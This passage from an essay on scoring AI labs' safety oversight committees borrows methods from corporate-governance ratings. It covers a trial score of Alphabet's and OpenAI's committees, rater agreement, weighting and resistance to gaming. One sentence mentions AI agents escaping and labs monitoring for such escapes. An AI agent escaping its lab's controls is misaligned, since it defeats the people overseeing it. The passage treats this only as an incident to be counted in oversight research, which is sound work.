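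Assessors also need to avoid crediting one committee twice. Gompers and colleagues had a similar problem, because a company's own rules and the law of its state could provide the same takeover defence. They counted the defence in both subtotals but only once in the overall index. Google's Trust and Compliance Council could likewise appear on both the lab's sheet and the parent's, but count only once in the group's score.

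Listing each body's members helps catch less obvious duplication. Alphabet's audit and risk committees have the same members, so the risk committee adds a remit and some meetings but no new independent judgement.

### A trial on two committees

The score might look like this for Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The marks are one reading of public evidence, and another assessor could easily give different marks.

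| | Alphabet's committee | OpenAI's committee |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Not disclosed | 0.6 |
| Expertise | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Independence | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Stop authority | 0 | 0.7 |
| Disclosure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | **0.32 to 0.52** | **0.58** |
| **Lowest of information, independence and stop authority** | **0** | **0.4** |

Alphabet's committee scores 0 for stop authority under the rule for charters above. Nobody outside Alphabet knows whether Gemini's test results reach the committee. OpenAI's committee scores 0.7 for its power over releases and the two delays it reportedly requested. It doesn't score higher because its power over training is unclear. The overlap between OpenAI's two boards lowers the committee's score for independence.

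OpenAI's lead largely disappears if the assessor scores Alphabet's full board instead of its committee. The board has general legal authority over the company but no specific written power over models, so it might get 0.3 for stop authority. Managers update it regularly on AI, so it would get about 0.5 for information. With 0.5 for independence, its headline figure would be 0.3, against 0.4 for OpenAI's committee. Two careful assessors could easily differ by more than this 0.1 gap. The choice of body changed Alphabet's result more than any plausible change to a single mark for its committee would have, so a published score should always name the body it describes.

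### Checking the score

#### Agreement between raters

Two people should score the same evidence independently. Their rate of agreement can be misleading if most answers are the same. Suppose two assessors each examine 20 committees and each decide that two of them can stop a model, but they choose different committees. They agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%, even though they don't agree on any committee that has the power.

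Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

1. Each assessor says yes for 10% of the committees and no for 90%.
2. By chance alone, both would say yes 1% of the time and both would say no 81% of the time, which makes 82% agreement.
3. Kappa is the actual agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement: (0.80 - 0.82) / (1 - 0.82), or about -0.11.

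A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these assessors agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. For marks in steps of 0.1, weighted kappa counts small disagreements less than large ones.

Stelling and colleagues had one researcher score each section and two others review all the scores, which they then revised until few disagreements remained. This probably removed many mistakes, but it does not show how closely a second team working independently would have matched their scores.

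#### Sensitivity to weights

A lab's rank should not depend on a weight chosen for convenience. In the example above, if the other components share the remaining weight equally, Lab A has the higher average when stop authority counts for less than a third of the total, and Lab B does when it counts for more. An assessor who publishes the average should also publish that threshold. The OECD and European Commission handbook recommends varying the weights and other choices together and reporting how much each ranking changes.

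Changing the method between editions causes a related problem. Daines and colleagues found that ISS's marks for takeover defences in 2005 and 2006 had a correlation of only 0.25, compared with 0.94 for The Corporate Library's. Companies rarely change these defences, so ISS's marks may have moved because ISS changed its formula. An assessor of AI labs that improves its method should rescore the previous year under the new rules, so that readers can tell a change in a lab from a change in the method.

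#### Prediction of later conduct

A good score should help predict what a lab will do next. An assessor could record the scores on a fixed date and then check, for example, whether each lab published the safety reports it had promised, or delayed a model that failed the lab's own tests. Recording the scores first matters because it is easy to find patterns in past data. ISS said it ran more than 4,000 statistical tests to build its 2005 rating. Even if none of the factors were related to performance, about 200 of those tests would have looked significant at the usual 5% level.

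There are too few AI labs for a convincing statistical test. Suppose an assessor ranks nine labs and three of them later have a serious failure. A random ranking would put all three in the bottom three only once in 84 tries, so that result would be impressive. But it would put at least two of them there 19 times in 84, or about 23% of the time, so anything short of a perfect prediction would be hard to distinguish from luck.

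Counting the incidents that labs report would make matters worse. Daines and colleagues note that a company can correct its accounts only if somebody detects the error, so a correction is also a sign that some controls work. Similarly, a lab with good monitoring may report more escapes by its AI agents than a lab that isn't looking for them. It would be better to use events that outsiders can observe without the lab's cooperation, such as a missing safety report or a court's findings.

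#### Resistance to documents written for the score

Companies respond to ratings. Daines and colleagues cite a survey of company directors in which ISS came third among the groups that influenced boards most, behind institutional investors and analysts. Bebchuk and colleagues criticise ratings with very long lists of items, such as GMI's, which had more than 600. They argue that a company can make irrelevant changes to raise its rating and then use the better rating to avoid the few changes that matter.

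A short list makes this harder, but a lab can still write a document to fit it. Lawyers could need only an afternoon to give a safety committee the power to halt releases. A written power alone therefore earns no more than 0.5 for stop authority in the illustrative score. To score higher, the lab has to show that someone has used the power, or has rehearsed using it in front of an outsider.

A lab could still stage an easy rehearsal on an unimportant training run. The assessor can respond by choosing the run and the day. More generally, it can keep the score's components fixed, so that scores remain comparable, while changing which decisions it examines each year. This requires the lab's cooperation, and an assessor with only public documents must accept that some labs' oversight will look better than it is.

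### A profile or one number

The simplest way to avoid a misleading total is to publish a profile of all five marks instead and let readers decide which matter to them. The profile would show Lab A's zero, which an average of 0.60 would hide. A regulator may care most about stop authority, while a researcher considering a job may care more about whether safety staff can reach the board. Someone who wants to improve a lab needs the separate marks in any case, because a total does not show what to fix.

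Readers still have to compare labs. An investor with shares in several groups cannot study five marks and their evidence for each one, and a regulator with a small staff has to decide whom to inspect first. If assessors refuse to rank labs, journalists will probably average the marks themselves, and averaging is the rule that treats Lab A most generously.

Profiles are enough to compare two labs without weights when one lab does at least as well as the other on every component. That condition does not hold for Labs A and B, or for the two real committees.

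The Corporate Library's grades suggest a compromise. A company with a significant problem in one of the four graded areas could get no better than a C, however good the other three were, and a company with problems in two areas could get no better than a D. A grade for AI oversight could work the same way, with the weakest component named beside it. Lab A's entry would then be "0, stop authority", which is short enough for a ranking and shows what the lab lacks.
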